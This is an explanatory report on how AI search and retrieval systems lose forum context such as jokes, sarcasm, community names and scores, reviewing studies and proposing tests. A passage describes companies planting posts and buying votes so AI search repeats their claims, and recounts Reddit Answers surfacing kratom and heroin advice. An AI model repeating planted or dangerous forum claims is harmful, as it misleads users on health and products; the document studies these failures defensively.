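Goyal and colleagues argue that closer matches elsewhere don't explain why the system retrieves posts from outside the original community. In a sample of 589 questions, the average cosine similarity to the question was 0.79 for the post it was based on and 0.60 for the retrieved posts. This comparison favors the original post, because the researchers made each question by rewriting that post. Still, the system missed the original post for more than half of the questions, and it was more likely to find posts with higher scores.

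### Which comments the system selects

To learn which comments become part of an answer, Goyal and colleagues compared selected and unselected comments within the same thread. Comments in one thread share a topic, a community and an audience, so those factors can't explain why the system picked one over another. In simplified form, the statistical model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*₁ × score percentile + *β*₂ × top-level + *β*₃ × length + …

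where *p* is the probability that the system selects a comment, and *α* is a separate constant for each thread. The score percentile gives the comment's rank by score within its thread, and a top-level comment is one that answers the opening post directly. The table shows how much each feature multiplies the odds of selection, *p* / (1 − *p*), with the other features held fixed.

| Feature of the comment | Odds of selection multiplied by |
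|---|---|
| Higher score percentile (one standard deviation) | 2.88 |
| Contains a link | 2.25 |
| Top-level | 1.97 |
| Longer (one standard deviation) | 1.79 |
| Posted later (one standard deviation) | 0.73 |
| Pinned to the top of the thread | 0.05 |
| Marked as an official moderator comment | 0.01 |

A comment with a 10 percent chance of selection would have a 24 percent chance if its score percentile were one standard deviation higher. The median selected comment outscored 91 percent of the comments in its thread, compared with 45 percent for the median unselected comment. Selected comments also appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the opening post, versus 5.9 hours for the rest, so the system passes on the advantage early comments have in collecting votes.

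The preference for top-level comments makes it less likely that a correction will reach the answer. Readers would normally point out a mistake or a joke in a reply, but replies to other comments make up only 8 percent of the selected comments, compared with 47 percent of all comments. Excluding nearly all of moderators' official comments could also remove warnings that a popular suggestion is dangerous, although many of these comments are routine notices that would add nothing to an answer.

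These associations don't prove that the system uses the score. It may instead select comments that answer the question directly, which voters also like. Goyal and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with only top-level comments, since all of these respond to the opening post. The effect of the score percentile barely changed, at 2.86.

### What voters reward and what the system adds

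The researchers also measured the language of each comment and compared the kinds voters favored with the kinds the system selected. The last column of the table shows the system's preference with score, position and age held fixed.

| Language of the comment | Voters | Odds of selection | Odds with visibility held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Favor it | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| First-hand experience | Disfavor it | 0.79 | 0.86 |
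| Positive emotion | Disfavor it | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Toxic | Slightly favor it | No clear effect | 0.95 |

Voters and the system mostly favor the same kinds of comments, but the system also favors formal prose over personal accounts. Toxicity is an exception, which voters slightly favor and the system slightly disfavors. Among top-level comments, the results for formal language and first-hand experience persisted, but the result for positive emotion nearly disappeared.

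Writing the answer removes more of the personal voice. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 percent of the words in the quoted comments but 0.06 percent of those in the answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 also used far fewer of them than the comments did, so this isn't unique to Reddit Answers. It matters for judging accuracy because when "this worked for me" becomes "this can work," readers can no longer see that the evidence is one person's experience.

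Goyal and colleagues used two automatic methods to check 2,000 claims against the comments the system retrieved. Of these claims, 8.7 percent were unsupported according to both methods, and 31.1 percent according to at least one. The researchers did not test whether the answers were true. A false claim would pass the check if a retrieved comment had made it, so an answer that repeated a joke as advice would count as supported.

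The study has no results on jokes either. The researchers addressed them only when preparing the questions, by filtering out posts that were mainly jokes or memes. Joke comments could still enter the answers, but the researchers did not count them or report how many of the 8,590 communities were joke communities.

The selection results suggest that jokes written as short, rude retorts would do badly, while a long, formal parody of expert advice has the features that the system favors. Ranking comments within their own thread avoids comparing raw scores from communities of very different sizes, but in a joke community, the comment at the 91st percentile is likely to be one of the best jokes.

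### Heroin and kratom in a medical community

In October 2025, a health worker posted in r/familymedicine and noticed a link to an AI-written answer below the post. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that Reddit's app had added the link under the heading "Related Answers", titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids". The answer suggested kratom, a plant extract that US regulators warn can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. The first post the answer cited told people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom, according to the complaint quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025).

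The health worker then asked Reddit Answers about medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services. Another mentioned a user who said heroin had saved their life but had also led to addiction. Futurism's *Reddit's AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids* reproduces the quotation in that answer: "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances." The answer left out what "those instances" referred to.

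The complaint said that readers could easily mistake such answers for information endorsed by the subreddit, and asked Reddit to let medical communities opt out. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin for pain* reported that moderators of other health subreddits also said they could not turn the feature off or flag a dangerous answer. In response, Reddit stopped showing "Related Answers" on sensitive topics below posts. It also said that Reddit Answers already excluded private, quarantined and adult communities, and some mature topics. The moderators of r/familymedicine kept a notice at the top of the page telling users to disregard anything from Reddit Answers.

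Much of the danger came from the advice itself. The people who recommended kratom and heroin were probably sincere, so their comments had no irony markers to lose, and even a perfect sarcasm detector would have let them through. Checking medical claims or declining some questions would address that problem.

The loss of community context was a separate problem, and it affected the kratom answer most. Reddit placed the answer below a post in r/familymedicine, which made it look as if a medical community that hadn't written it supported it. Hiding such links fixes the placement, but doesn't by itself keep the same comment out of answers to direct questions about kratom.

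### Community names beside quotations

Google has since begun to show readers more about where forum quotations come from. In May 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced that Google's AI answers would preview posts from public discussions and social media, with a creator's name, handle or community beside the link. In Google's example, someone who wants to photograph the northern lights sees advice on exposure time from a named photography forum.

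The stated purpose of showing a community's name is to help people decide which discussions to read or join. Budaraju does not say whether the model receives the name or gives it any weight when choosing and summarizing posts. If software adds the name after the model has finished the answer, the label could alert readers to a joke community but couldn't stop the model from using its posts. Reddit Answers already displayed subreddit names during Goyal and colleagues' audit, but outsiders can't tell from this how it selects comments. Testing whether the name affects selection would require changing it in the model's input while keeping the comment the same.

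A label also helps only readers who know the community or can guess its purpose from the name. Someone who has never heard of r/shittyaskscience can probably guess its purpose, but r/trees, which is about cannabis, would look like a good source on pruning.

### Posts planted for AI search

Besides jokes and honest mistakes, forums can contain covert marketing. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental treatments, banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy. Its moderators said that companies selling these products were secretly posting there so that AI search engines would pick up their claims.

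Planting a claim can be easy when few sources cover the subject. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast co-host, published a blog post ranking himself first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. A day later, Google listed him first among journalists known for eating hot dogs, according to the Miami Herald. Google said that most such examples come from unrealistic searches and that its ranking blocks the overwhelming majority of spam.

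Votes are less reliable as evidence when companies plant posts, especially if they also arrange upvotes. If a system favors the highest-scoring comments in each thread, a planted comment only has to outscore the others there, which a few accounts could achieve in a quiet subreddit.

A little manipulation could make scores misleading, as the invented technical community from the earlier comparison of scores shows. Of every 1,000 comments there, 60 accurate and 16 inaccurate ones reach 40 points, so a comment with that score is 79 percent likely to be accurate. If companies added 44 false comments to those 1,000 and bought enough votes to push each one past 40 points, that chance would fall to 50 percent. Of all the community's comments, 57 percent would still be accurate, down from 60 percent, so a high-scoring comment would be slightly less likely to be accurate than one picked at random.

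## Showing retrieved comments to the model

After a search system retrieves comments, developers decide whether to put each one in the model's prompt alone or with its community, the message it replies to, and its score. They also decide whether the instructions mention jokes. Developers can change these choices without retraining the model, which makes them much easier to test than choices about pretraining.

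### Sarcastic passages among the search results

The most direct experiment used encyclopedia text instead of forum comments. In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Talamadupula and colleagues (2024) gave models questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, with ten Wikipedia passages for each. A language model, Llama 3 70B, had rewritten some of the passages to be sarcastic. Some rewrites changed only the tone. For others, Llama 3 first distorted the facts, including any that answered the question, and then added the sarcasm.

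The researchers compared four sets of passages. The first contained the original text, and the second replaced every passage with an accurate sarcastic version. For the third, they inserted a distorted sarcastic passage right before each of the first two correct passages and replaced a fifth of the irrelevant passages with accurate sarcastic versions. For the fourth, they added the distorted passages to the search collection and let the search software pick ten passages. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over 11 models.

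| Prompt | Original passages | Accurate sarcasm | Distorted sarcasm, placed by hand | Distorted sarcasm, found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9 | 45.1 | 39.7 | 41.2 |
| Warning and correct sarcasm tags | 45.6 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 42.2 |
| Warning and tags from a classifier | 45.1 | 44.9 | 40.5 | 42.0 |

The warning was an instruction to consider the intent behind each passage, and the tags marked whether each passage was sarcastic. The models found the facts equally well whether or not the passages were sarcastic. Distorted sarcastic passages lowered their scores by about four or five points, and the warning with correct tags recovered about one point.

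The drop doesn't prove that the models misunderstood sarcasm. Models would probably also make mistakes when two neutrally worded passages contradict each other, and none of the four sets included distorted passages in a neutral tone to test this.

Reichman and colleagues tested the warning and the tags separately on one model, Llama 2 7B.

| Prompt for Llama 2 7B | Original passages | Accurate sarcasm | Distorted, placed by hand | Distorted, found by search |
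|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.6 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| Tags only | 45.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 43.2 |
| Warning only | 49.2 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 45.1 |
| Both | 49.6 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.2 |

They conclude that the warning matters most. But it also raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the original passages, which contained no sarcasm, so much of its benefit must have another cause. The tags made no difference when the sarcastic passages were factually accurate, but added 2.4 and 1.6 points when they were false. This fits the idea that knowing which passages are sarcastic helps a model discount them, so the tags' smaller gain is better evidence for labeling jokes.

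The scoring may explain part of the warning's effect. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. Asked who wrote the music for the new *Blade Runner* film, one model listed the right composers, the composer of the 1982 original and an orchestra, and got full credit. A warning that makes a model more likely to list several possibilities would raise this score. When the researchers asked for answers of one to three words and measured their overlap with the expected answer, the warning and tags slightly lowered the average overlap on all four sets. The researchers suggest that the models had difficulty keeping answers short while also taking intent into account.

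The benefit also varied by model. With distorted passages placed by hand, the warning and correct tags raised Llama 2 7B's score by 4.1 points but left the much larger Qwen2 72B's unchanged. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such passages would mislead a search product today.

Putting the tag after the passage rather than before it raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy by about half a point on average, and by 2.2 points on the set with distortions placed by hand. The late position of a "/s" is a drawback in pretraining, but it matters less in a prompt because the model processes the whole comment before it starts to answer.

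The order of the passages made as much difference as the warning and tags combined. Llama 2 7B scored 41.4 percent when the distorted passage came before the correct one and 45.5 percent when it came after. A system that sorts comments by score could therefore reduce accuracy by putting a popular joke above a correct answer.

Passages of distorted sarcasm made up 4.5 percent of the collection but were the top result for 10 to 16 percent of questions, depending on the search software. However, the researchers had made these passages from text that the software had already retrieved for the same questions, so the passages were bound to match well.

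The sarcasm was also unusually easy to spot. A small classifier trained on Reddit comments recognized it with 96.9 percent accuracy, compared with 66.9 percent on real Reddit comments from SARC. The tags in a working forum system would contain many more mistakes than the tags in the experiment.

### Rewriting passages in a neutral tone

Another approach is to remove the sarcasm before the answering model receives the text. In a follow-up paper, *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to translate passages from one emotional tone to another. The training examples were passages that five language models had rewritten in 11 tones, including anger, fear and sarcasm. They then used the trained model to rewrite every retrieved passage in a neutral tone and compared the results with those from the same model without this training. The table averages the scores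 of four answering models from the Llama 2 and Qwen2 families. Every prompt also included the warning and tags from the first study.

| Passages in the prompt | Accurate sarcasm | Distorted, placed by hand | Distorted, found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sarcastic | 46.1 | 43.3 | 44.4 |
| Neutralized without special training | 47.9 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Neutralized by the trained model | 48.9 | 43.6 | 44.5 |

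Neutral rewriting by the trained model added 2.8 points on average when the sarcastic passages were accurate and almost nothing when some were distorted. Rewriting by a model without the special training lowered the average on both sets with distortions. The effect also varied by model. On the set with distortions placed by hand, Llama 2 70B gained 4.5 points, while Llama 2 7B lost 3.1.

Reichman and colleagues explain the missing gain by noting that models occasionally treat sarcasm as a sign that a passage is untrustworthy, and rewriting removes that sign. It turns a distorted sarcastic passage into a false statement in a calm tone. The near-zero average change suggests that these models made little use of the sign. Rewriting could do more harm to a model that is better at recognizing sarcasm.

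In one of their examples, the trained model turned a real Reddit comment, "how dare you lie about Glorious Best Buy, that computer is only $1999.99", into "The price of the Glorious Best Buy computer is $1999.99." This keeps the price but loses the complaint that it was too high. In a human evaluation, raters mostly judged that the trained model preserved factual content at least as well as the untrained one. That fidelity is a problem for jokes, because the writer doesn't mean the literal content. For example, a faithful neutral version of the pizza glue comment would still recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

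A pipeline that needs neutral text could reduce the risk by tagging sarcastic comments before rewriting them and keeping the tags with the rewritten versions. It could also leave these comments out, but it would then lose the accurate ones, which gained most from rewriting.

### Which source a model sides with

A label can name a comment's source instead of its tone. Schuster and colleagues tested how such labels affect 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They changed one fact at a time about 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Because the entities are invented, a model can't have learned the right answer in training.

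Each prompt contained two tables that differed in a single fact, such as Sarah Kim's date of birth, and a question about that fact with two possible answers. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer, first without sources and then with a source named above each table. For one pair, the preference for the source of answer A is

preference = *P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources)

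If a model gives one date 50 percent without sources, and 62 percent when a government registry supports that date and a social media user supports the other, its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs. They also repeated each prompt with the tables in the opposite order, because many models favor the first or second answer regardless of content.

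The sources were invented too. Newspapers and government agencies had made-up place names, individuals had common American names, and social media users had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505, modeled on the names Reddit suggests to new users. In the 13 models' combined ranking, government came first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users.

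All 13 models also preferred a fact with any named source to one marked "No source available". When the researchers left the source line off the second table entirely, naming an institution usually still helped, but less, while naming an individual or a social media user helped with some models and hurt with others. Adding only a username to a forum comment may therefore do little to make a model favor it.

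In every model, accounts with at least 1,000 followers had an advantage over accounts with fewer than 100. To check whether large numbers alone explained this, the researchers repeated the newspaper version of the test with "circulation" replaced by "Article ID", and the advantage disappeared. Username style, such as a real-looking name instead of a random phrase, had no consistent effect.

These results don't show how a model would treat r/AskHistorians or a joke community. The social media sources were usernames without any community, the text was a table with no tone, and both facts in a pair were equally plausible. A forum joke is often less plausible than the serious answer, so the model can use plausibility as well as the source label. The models also had to pick an answer without reasoning first. In a separate test that let them reply "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave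 that option an average probability below 13 percent, even though nothing in the prompt settled the question.

Asking a model which sources it prefers is an unreliable substitute for testing how it resolves conflicts between them. The researchers asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, across 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 38 of them, the model's answer was the opposite of the preference it had shown when resolving conflicts.

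### When the same text appears twice

Repetition can overturn these rankings. Schuster and colleagues pitted a government agency against social media users and changed how often the users' version appeared.

| How the prompt presented the social media version | Average shift away from the government version |
|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
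| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

When shown two social media tables, every model favored them over the government source, even when both tables came from the same account and the second added no evidence. The models still favored the government source when a single social media table named two users. Repeating the text evidently affected their answers much more than increasing the number of people behind it.

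Forum threads repeat text in ways similar to this test. Users paste copypasta into many threads, and a system that cuts pages into overlapping passages can retrieve the same joke twice. People who correct a mistake often quote it first, so a prompt that includes both posts may contain the false claim twice and the true one once. Removing duplicate passages would help with the first two cases but not with quotations inside corrections.

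The researchers also instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This moved the models back toward the government source, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking. The largest Llama model was the main exception.

Additional training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B so that, when one table appeared twice, it gave the same answers the original model gave when the table appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources conflicted. The training examples had included neither kind of source, only newspapers and individuals. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers caution that the method may not work on more realistic text.

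### Labels with real names

Showing real names also brings in whatever the model learned about them in pretraining. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on two versions of the same news story, research paper or product offer that differed only in the source named. Several models consistently favored some sources, and larger models usually had stronger preferences.

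The models' preferences depended on the papers' subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for health papers, but 19 percent for computer vision papers. This is encouraging for forum labels, because a subreddit's name is also evidence about some subjects and not others. If the result carries over to forums, a model might give r/familymedicine more weight for questions about medication than for questions about pizza.

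Less encouragingly, GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name but only 53 percent under its handle, @apfactcheck. Subreddit names are also run together, and some are puns or private jokes. A short description beside the name, such as "a parody of science questions", would save the model from guessing what the subreddit is.

Khan and colleagues found that some models favored sources with fewer followers, which conflicts with Schuster and colleagues' findings. Khan and colleagues used the follower counts of news outlets and asked which story met higher journalistic standards, while Schuster and colleagues compared tiny accounts with much larger ones and asked for a fact. Models also responded differently when a source's age was written as "established in" a given year than when it was written as a number of years. A raw count, such as a Reddit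 score, seems to be an unreliable way to tell a model how much support a source has.

Vaguely telling models not to favor any particular news source also barely changed their choices and sometimes strengthened their preference. A specific instruction worked better in a shopping task. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to focus on price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48 to 70 percent. "Treat posts from parody communities as jokes" is similarly specific, so it may work better than a general appeal to be careful with sources, though the researchers didn't test such an instruction.

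Source labels can also make a model pass over better information. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched for products, hotels and papers on a user's behalf. When an item from a favored source met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavored source, the models still chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. They almost never chose the worse item when it came from the disfavored source. Hiding the sources weakened the preference, as did adding information missing from the listings. Song and colleagues suggest that models fall back on preconceptions about a source when details are missing. If so, a forum label might most influence how a model judges short comments without context, because the model has little else to judge them by.

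A label may change how a model rates a text without changing whether it catches a mistake. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) tested a model on the same answers labeled either as its own or as another assistant's. The model rated its "own" answers 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, but corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The mistakes were too easy to show whether the label would affect its ability to catch harder ones.

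Developers can also use the source to rank documents before the model receives them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes adding a reliability rating for each type of source, so that less reliable documents rank lower. This doesn't depend on how a model interprets a label. It works only if the metadata identifies the unreliable documents, so on Reddit it would need a rating for each community.

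### Keeping the page's structure

A system can give the model more of the original web page instead of writing labels. *HtmlRAG* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2024) compared several formats using pages that Bing found for 400 questions from each of six collections. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly on five of the collections.

| Format of the pages | ASQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
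|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 44.0 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 81.5 | 3.3 |
| Plain text | 59.8 | 41.0 | 59.8 | 93.5 | 8.8 |
| Markdown | 56.0 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 92.0 | 8.3 |
| Cleaned HTML | 58.8 | 42.3 | 58.0 | 95.0 | 10.8 |

Raw HTML did worst because most of it is styling and program code. Cleaned HTML, which keeps the tags but removes the code, beat plain text on three collections and lost on two, never by more than two points. With 400 questions, a score near 59 percent has a margin of error of about five points, so these results don't show which of the two is better. On the sixth collection, ELI5, which contains Reddit questions that need long answers, the answers based on plain text overlapped slightly more with the reference answers.

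Preserving a page's HTML structure takes more tokens. Tan and colleagues found that a raw web page averaged more than 80,000 tokens. Cleaned HTML kept about 6 percent of them and plain text about 3 percent, so the remaining tags took up nearly as many tokens as the words. They got their best results by also cutting pages down to the parts most relevant to the question. On a forum page, this would often remove the replies around a comment.

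The experiment is only loosely related to forums, because its questions were about facts on ordinary pages and did not depend on who was replying to whom. Cleaning also removed long attributes, the extra data inside HTML tags. If a forum stores a comment's score or depth in those attributes, cleaning would remove it but keep the tags. A few labeled lines written from the forum's records would contain the same information in far fewer tokens than HTML.

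### Satire given to current models

Controlled tests have given newer models some satire to read, but for a different purpose. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) uses 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Australian site The Betoota Advocate. It tests four small open models on these articles and two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 of the Betoota articles. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades how well each one identifies the target of the satire and explains how the satire works.

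Explaining satire on request is easier than noticing it unprompted in search results, because the request reveals that the article is a joke. The satire questions in *Phare* don't reveal this, but they test what a model repeats from memory, without a retrieved passage. A test closer to real retrieval would put one satirical comment among several sincere ones, ask an ordinary question, and vary only the satirical comment's label.

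### One comment written three ways

The invented comment below shows what these choices look like in a prompt. The token counts are estimates, since models divide text differently.

| Version | Text given to the model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Run it through the dishwasher twice. The heat seals the iron. | About 15 |
| With community and parent | Community: r/badkitchentips, a parody of cooking advice. In reply to: How do I get rust off a cast-iron pan? Comment: Run it through the dishwasher twice. The heat seals the iron. | About 50 |
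| With score and marker as well | Community: r/badkitchentips, a parody of cooking advice. In reply to: How do I get rust off a cast-iron pan? Score: 412, higher than 95% of the thread. Comment: Run it through the dishwasher twice. The heat seals the iron. /s | About 65 |

On its own, the comment reads like a tip from someone who has tried it. It also leaves out what goes in the dishwasher, so a model might apply the tip to the wrong object.

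The community line has the strongest case for being included. A joke community's name is strong evidence that a comment is a joke, and the studies of source labels show that models respond to names and take the subject into account. Those studies tested newspapers, journals, shops and usernames, so applying their results to subreddits is an assumption. The community's description takes up about half of the line's 15 tokens and helps when the name would mislead outsiders.

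The parent adds about 20 tokens here, but a long opening post could add hundreds unless the system shortens it. Including the parent helps only a little in detecting sarcasm, but it shows what the comment is about, which a model needs even when the comment is sincere.

Showing the score has the weakest support. Models don't interpret popularity figures consistently. If a model treats the score as a sign of accuracy, the 412 points and the thread percentile would both make the dishwasher advice look more reliable, so showing a score without the community name could be worse than showing no score.

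The "/s" takes up about two tokens, and the tag experiment suggests that it can help when placed at the end of the comment. The tags in that experiment used words to say that a passage was sarcastic, so a system might do better to spell the marker out as "the author marked this as sarcasm".

The average Reddit document in Dolma is roughly 250 tokens long. For ten comments of that length from different threads, adding all four items would take about 500 tokens, a fifth more than the bare text. If all ten came from one thread, the system could write the community and the question once, and the items would add fewer than 200 tokens.

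## Testing whether the lost context matters

Adding context to prompts or rebuilding a training corpus costs money, so a developer first needs to know whether the missing signals make a difference. Four tests can show this for a particular pipeline. In the first, the developer traces comments through the software, and in the second, people judge the comments. Neither needs a language model. The third changes one signal in a model's input. The fourth tests training data and is by far the most expensive because it requires training several models.

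### Tracing comments from page to text

The first test starts with a few hundred comments, saved as readers saw them, with the community, parent, score, flair and any irony marker. The developer gives each comment an ID, looks for it after every stage of the pipeline, and notes the stage where each signal disappears, which determines the repair. If the subreddit's name is still in the metadata, a small change to the code can put it back into the text, but if the crawler never saved it, someone has to collect the data again. A signal can also survive in a useless form, such as a score that is no longer attached to any comment.

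Random comments are a poor choice for this test because only about one Reddit comment in 400 ends in "/s", so a sample of 300 would usually include one or none. A better set might have 50 comments with "/s" at the end of a sentence, 50 with it on a separate line, and 50 from joke communities. The developer should also list the comments that the pipeline discards, since these may include corrections.

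### Asking people with and without context

In the second test, people judge comments both as they came out of the pipeline and in their original setting. They decide whether the writer meant the comment literally and whether it would be correct if taken literally. The second question needs judges who know the subject. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of how much one earlier comment can change how a reply reads. "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile until the reader learns that the previous person had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

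The same people can judge each comment twice, first without its context and then with it. The three students in Wallace and colleagues' irony study did this and changed 489 of 1,948 verdicts, about one in four, after seeing the context they had asked for. Differences between judges can't explain these changes, but people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it.

The alternative is to use separate groups of annotators. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) had one group label 6,846 Reddit comments with the parent comment visible and another group label them without it. The labels were hate, counter-hate (a reply that opposes hate) and neutral. Of the comments the first group labeled counter-hate, the second group labeled only 26 percent counter-hate, 55 percent neutral and 19 percent hate. Across all three labels, these figures imply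 that the groups disagreed on about 38 percent of comments.

Some of those differences would have occurred anyway, because two groups never agree completely even on identical text. Wallace and colleagues' students agreed on 84 percent of sentences, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. A third group should therefore also judge the comments without context. If the two groups without context disagree on 20 percent of comments, and the groups with and without context disagree on 38 percent, only the extra 18 percentage points are evidence that context matters.

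Adding context can change judges' verdicts without making them more accurate. To check accuracy, the developer can hide the marker in comments marked "/s" and see whether judges come closer to the author's meaning with or without the context. It also helps to count jokes mistaken for advice separately from advice mistaken for jokes, since the two errors cause different problems.

### Changing one signal in the model's input

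For the third test, the developer gives the model two inputs that are identical except for one signal. A search system, for example, would get the same question and the same comments in the same order twice, once with the subreddit's name beside one of the comments and once without it.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) follows this design with 5,000 multiple-choice questions. It adds a sentence before the final instruction stating that a majority, an expert, another AI assistant or a student chose a particular wrong option, and keeps everything else fixed. Another version instead adds a filler sentence stating that the question came from an evaluation set. A forum test needs a filler sentence too, because any added text might change the answer.

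When two labels produce different results, testing a version with no label shows which one is responsible. *Labels, Sources and Routes* used an unlabeled version to examine the model's slight preference for answers labeled as its own. Compared with unlabeled answers, those labeled as the model's own were rated about 0.06 points higher. Answers labeled as another assistant's were rated about 0.05 points lower, though this second difference could be due to chance.

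Tests should measure the model's answer rather than whether it can interpret the label. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports that three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record almost every time, but swapping the two sources' records changed the models' choices by at most 4 percentage points. A model might likewise identify a subreddit as a parody and still repeat its advice.

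Adding signals one at a time shows what each contributes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict whether Reddit comments had high or low scores for their community. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.58 from the comment alone, 0.61 with the community's name and description, and 0.62 with the parent as well. A small model trained on the task went from 0.65 to 0.66 and then 0.71, so the parent helped it much more than it helped GPT-4o. These scores measure how well models predict approval, not sincerity. They also show the parent's effect only when the model already has the community information.

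Testing the same inputs with and without the community's name makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model repeats a joke as advice for 100 of 500 inputs without context, and for 70 of the same inputs when the name is added. If adding the name stopped the error in 40 answers and introduced it in 10, the improvement is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.7 points. If the two groups had used different questions, the margin would be about 4.6 points. The developer should also run some identical inputs twice to see how often the answer changes by chance.

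### What happened when models saw the parent

A large experiment from October 2026 shows why developers can't assume context will improve automatic labels. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied 1.25 million comments in 270,967 reply threads on news sites. Crowd workers had earlier rated each comment without seeing its parent comment, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic.

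Yue and Vance gave the same question to Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Granite and Llama families. Haiku and Qwen labeled every comment, and the others labeled a 5 percent sample. Each model labeled the replies twice, once without the parent comment and once with it. For human labels made with the parent visible, Yue and Vance used Xenos and colleagues' dataset, in which five new raters had judged each comment.

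| Who labeled the replies | Number of replies | Called toxic without the parent | Called toxic with the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 980,520 | 22.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47,201 | 27.6% | 30.0% |
| Human raters | 9,903 | 7.2% | 1.2% |

Both Claude models judged replies more harshly when shown the parent comment, while the people who saw it were more lenient. On the 9,903 replies that people had judged in context, Haiku with the parent comment called 30.4 percent toxic, compared with 1.2 percent for the people. The human rate without the parent comment was 7.2 percent, but the drop may not be entirely due to the added context, because the raters who saw it were different people, recruited for their accuracy. Differences between raters can hardly explain the much larger gap between Haiku and the people who saw the parent comment.

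Much of the models' error came from the word "you". Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a second-person word and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Deeper replies in a thread contain more second-person words. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth in Haiku's labels but fell slightly in the crowd's. Changing "you" to the third person removed two thirds of this false rise when Haiku saw each comment alone. Among replies, showing Haiku the parent comment made the false rise larger.

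Two changes to the prompt increased the false rise. One told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic. The other gave it eight labeled examples, which also raised its kappa with the crowd from 0.25 to 0.27. An overall agreement score can therefore improve while the errors become more concentrated in one part of a thread.

This matters for pipelines that use a model to remove low-quality comments one at a time. Forum advice is full of "you", as in "you need to dry the pan first", and corrections usually appear in replies. A filter with Haiku's bias could discard both. The size of the effect depends on what the model is asked. Among comments that annotators had cleared of abuse or hate speech in two sets of Reddit comments, Haiku flagged those with "you" 11 and 24 points more often than those without when it was asked about toxicity. When it was asked specifically about abuse or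 hate speech, the gaps were 5 and 3 points.

Yue and Vance did not ask about sarcasm, so their figures don't show how often a model would mislabel it. Sarcasm and toxicity overlap, however. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), context was crucial for recognizing sarcasm in about 13 percent of 64 toxic examples. A developer who labels sarcasm automatically should compare the labels with human ones at each depth and in each type of community. The human judges need to see the same context as the model, or disagreements caused by different context will be counted as errors.

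### Comparing trained models

The fourth test checks whether labeling training comments with their subreddit stops a model from learning jokes as facts. At least three models should train on the same comments in the same order, one with no labels, one with each comment's real subreddit, and one with the subreddit names shuffled at random among the comments. The third model shows how much of any gain comes from the extra tokens alone, since extra tokens helped in the earlier experiments even when they carried no information. Repeating each run with different random starting values shows how much the results vary by chance.

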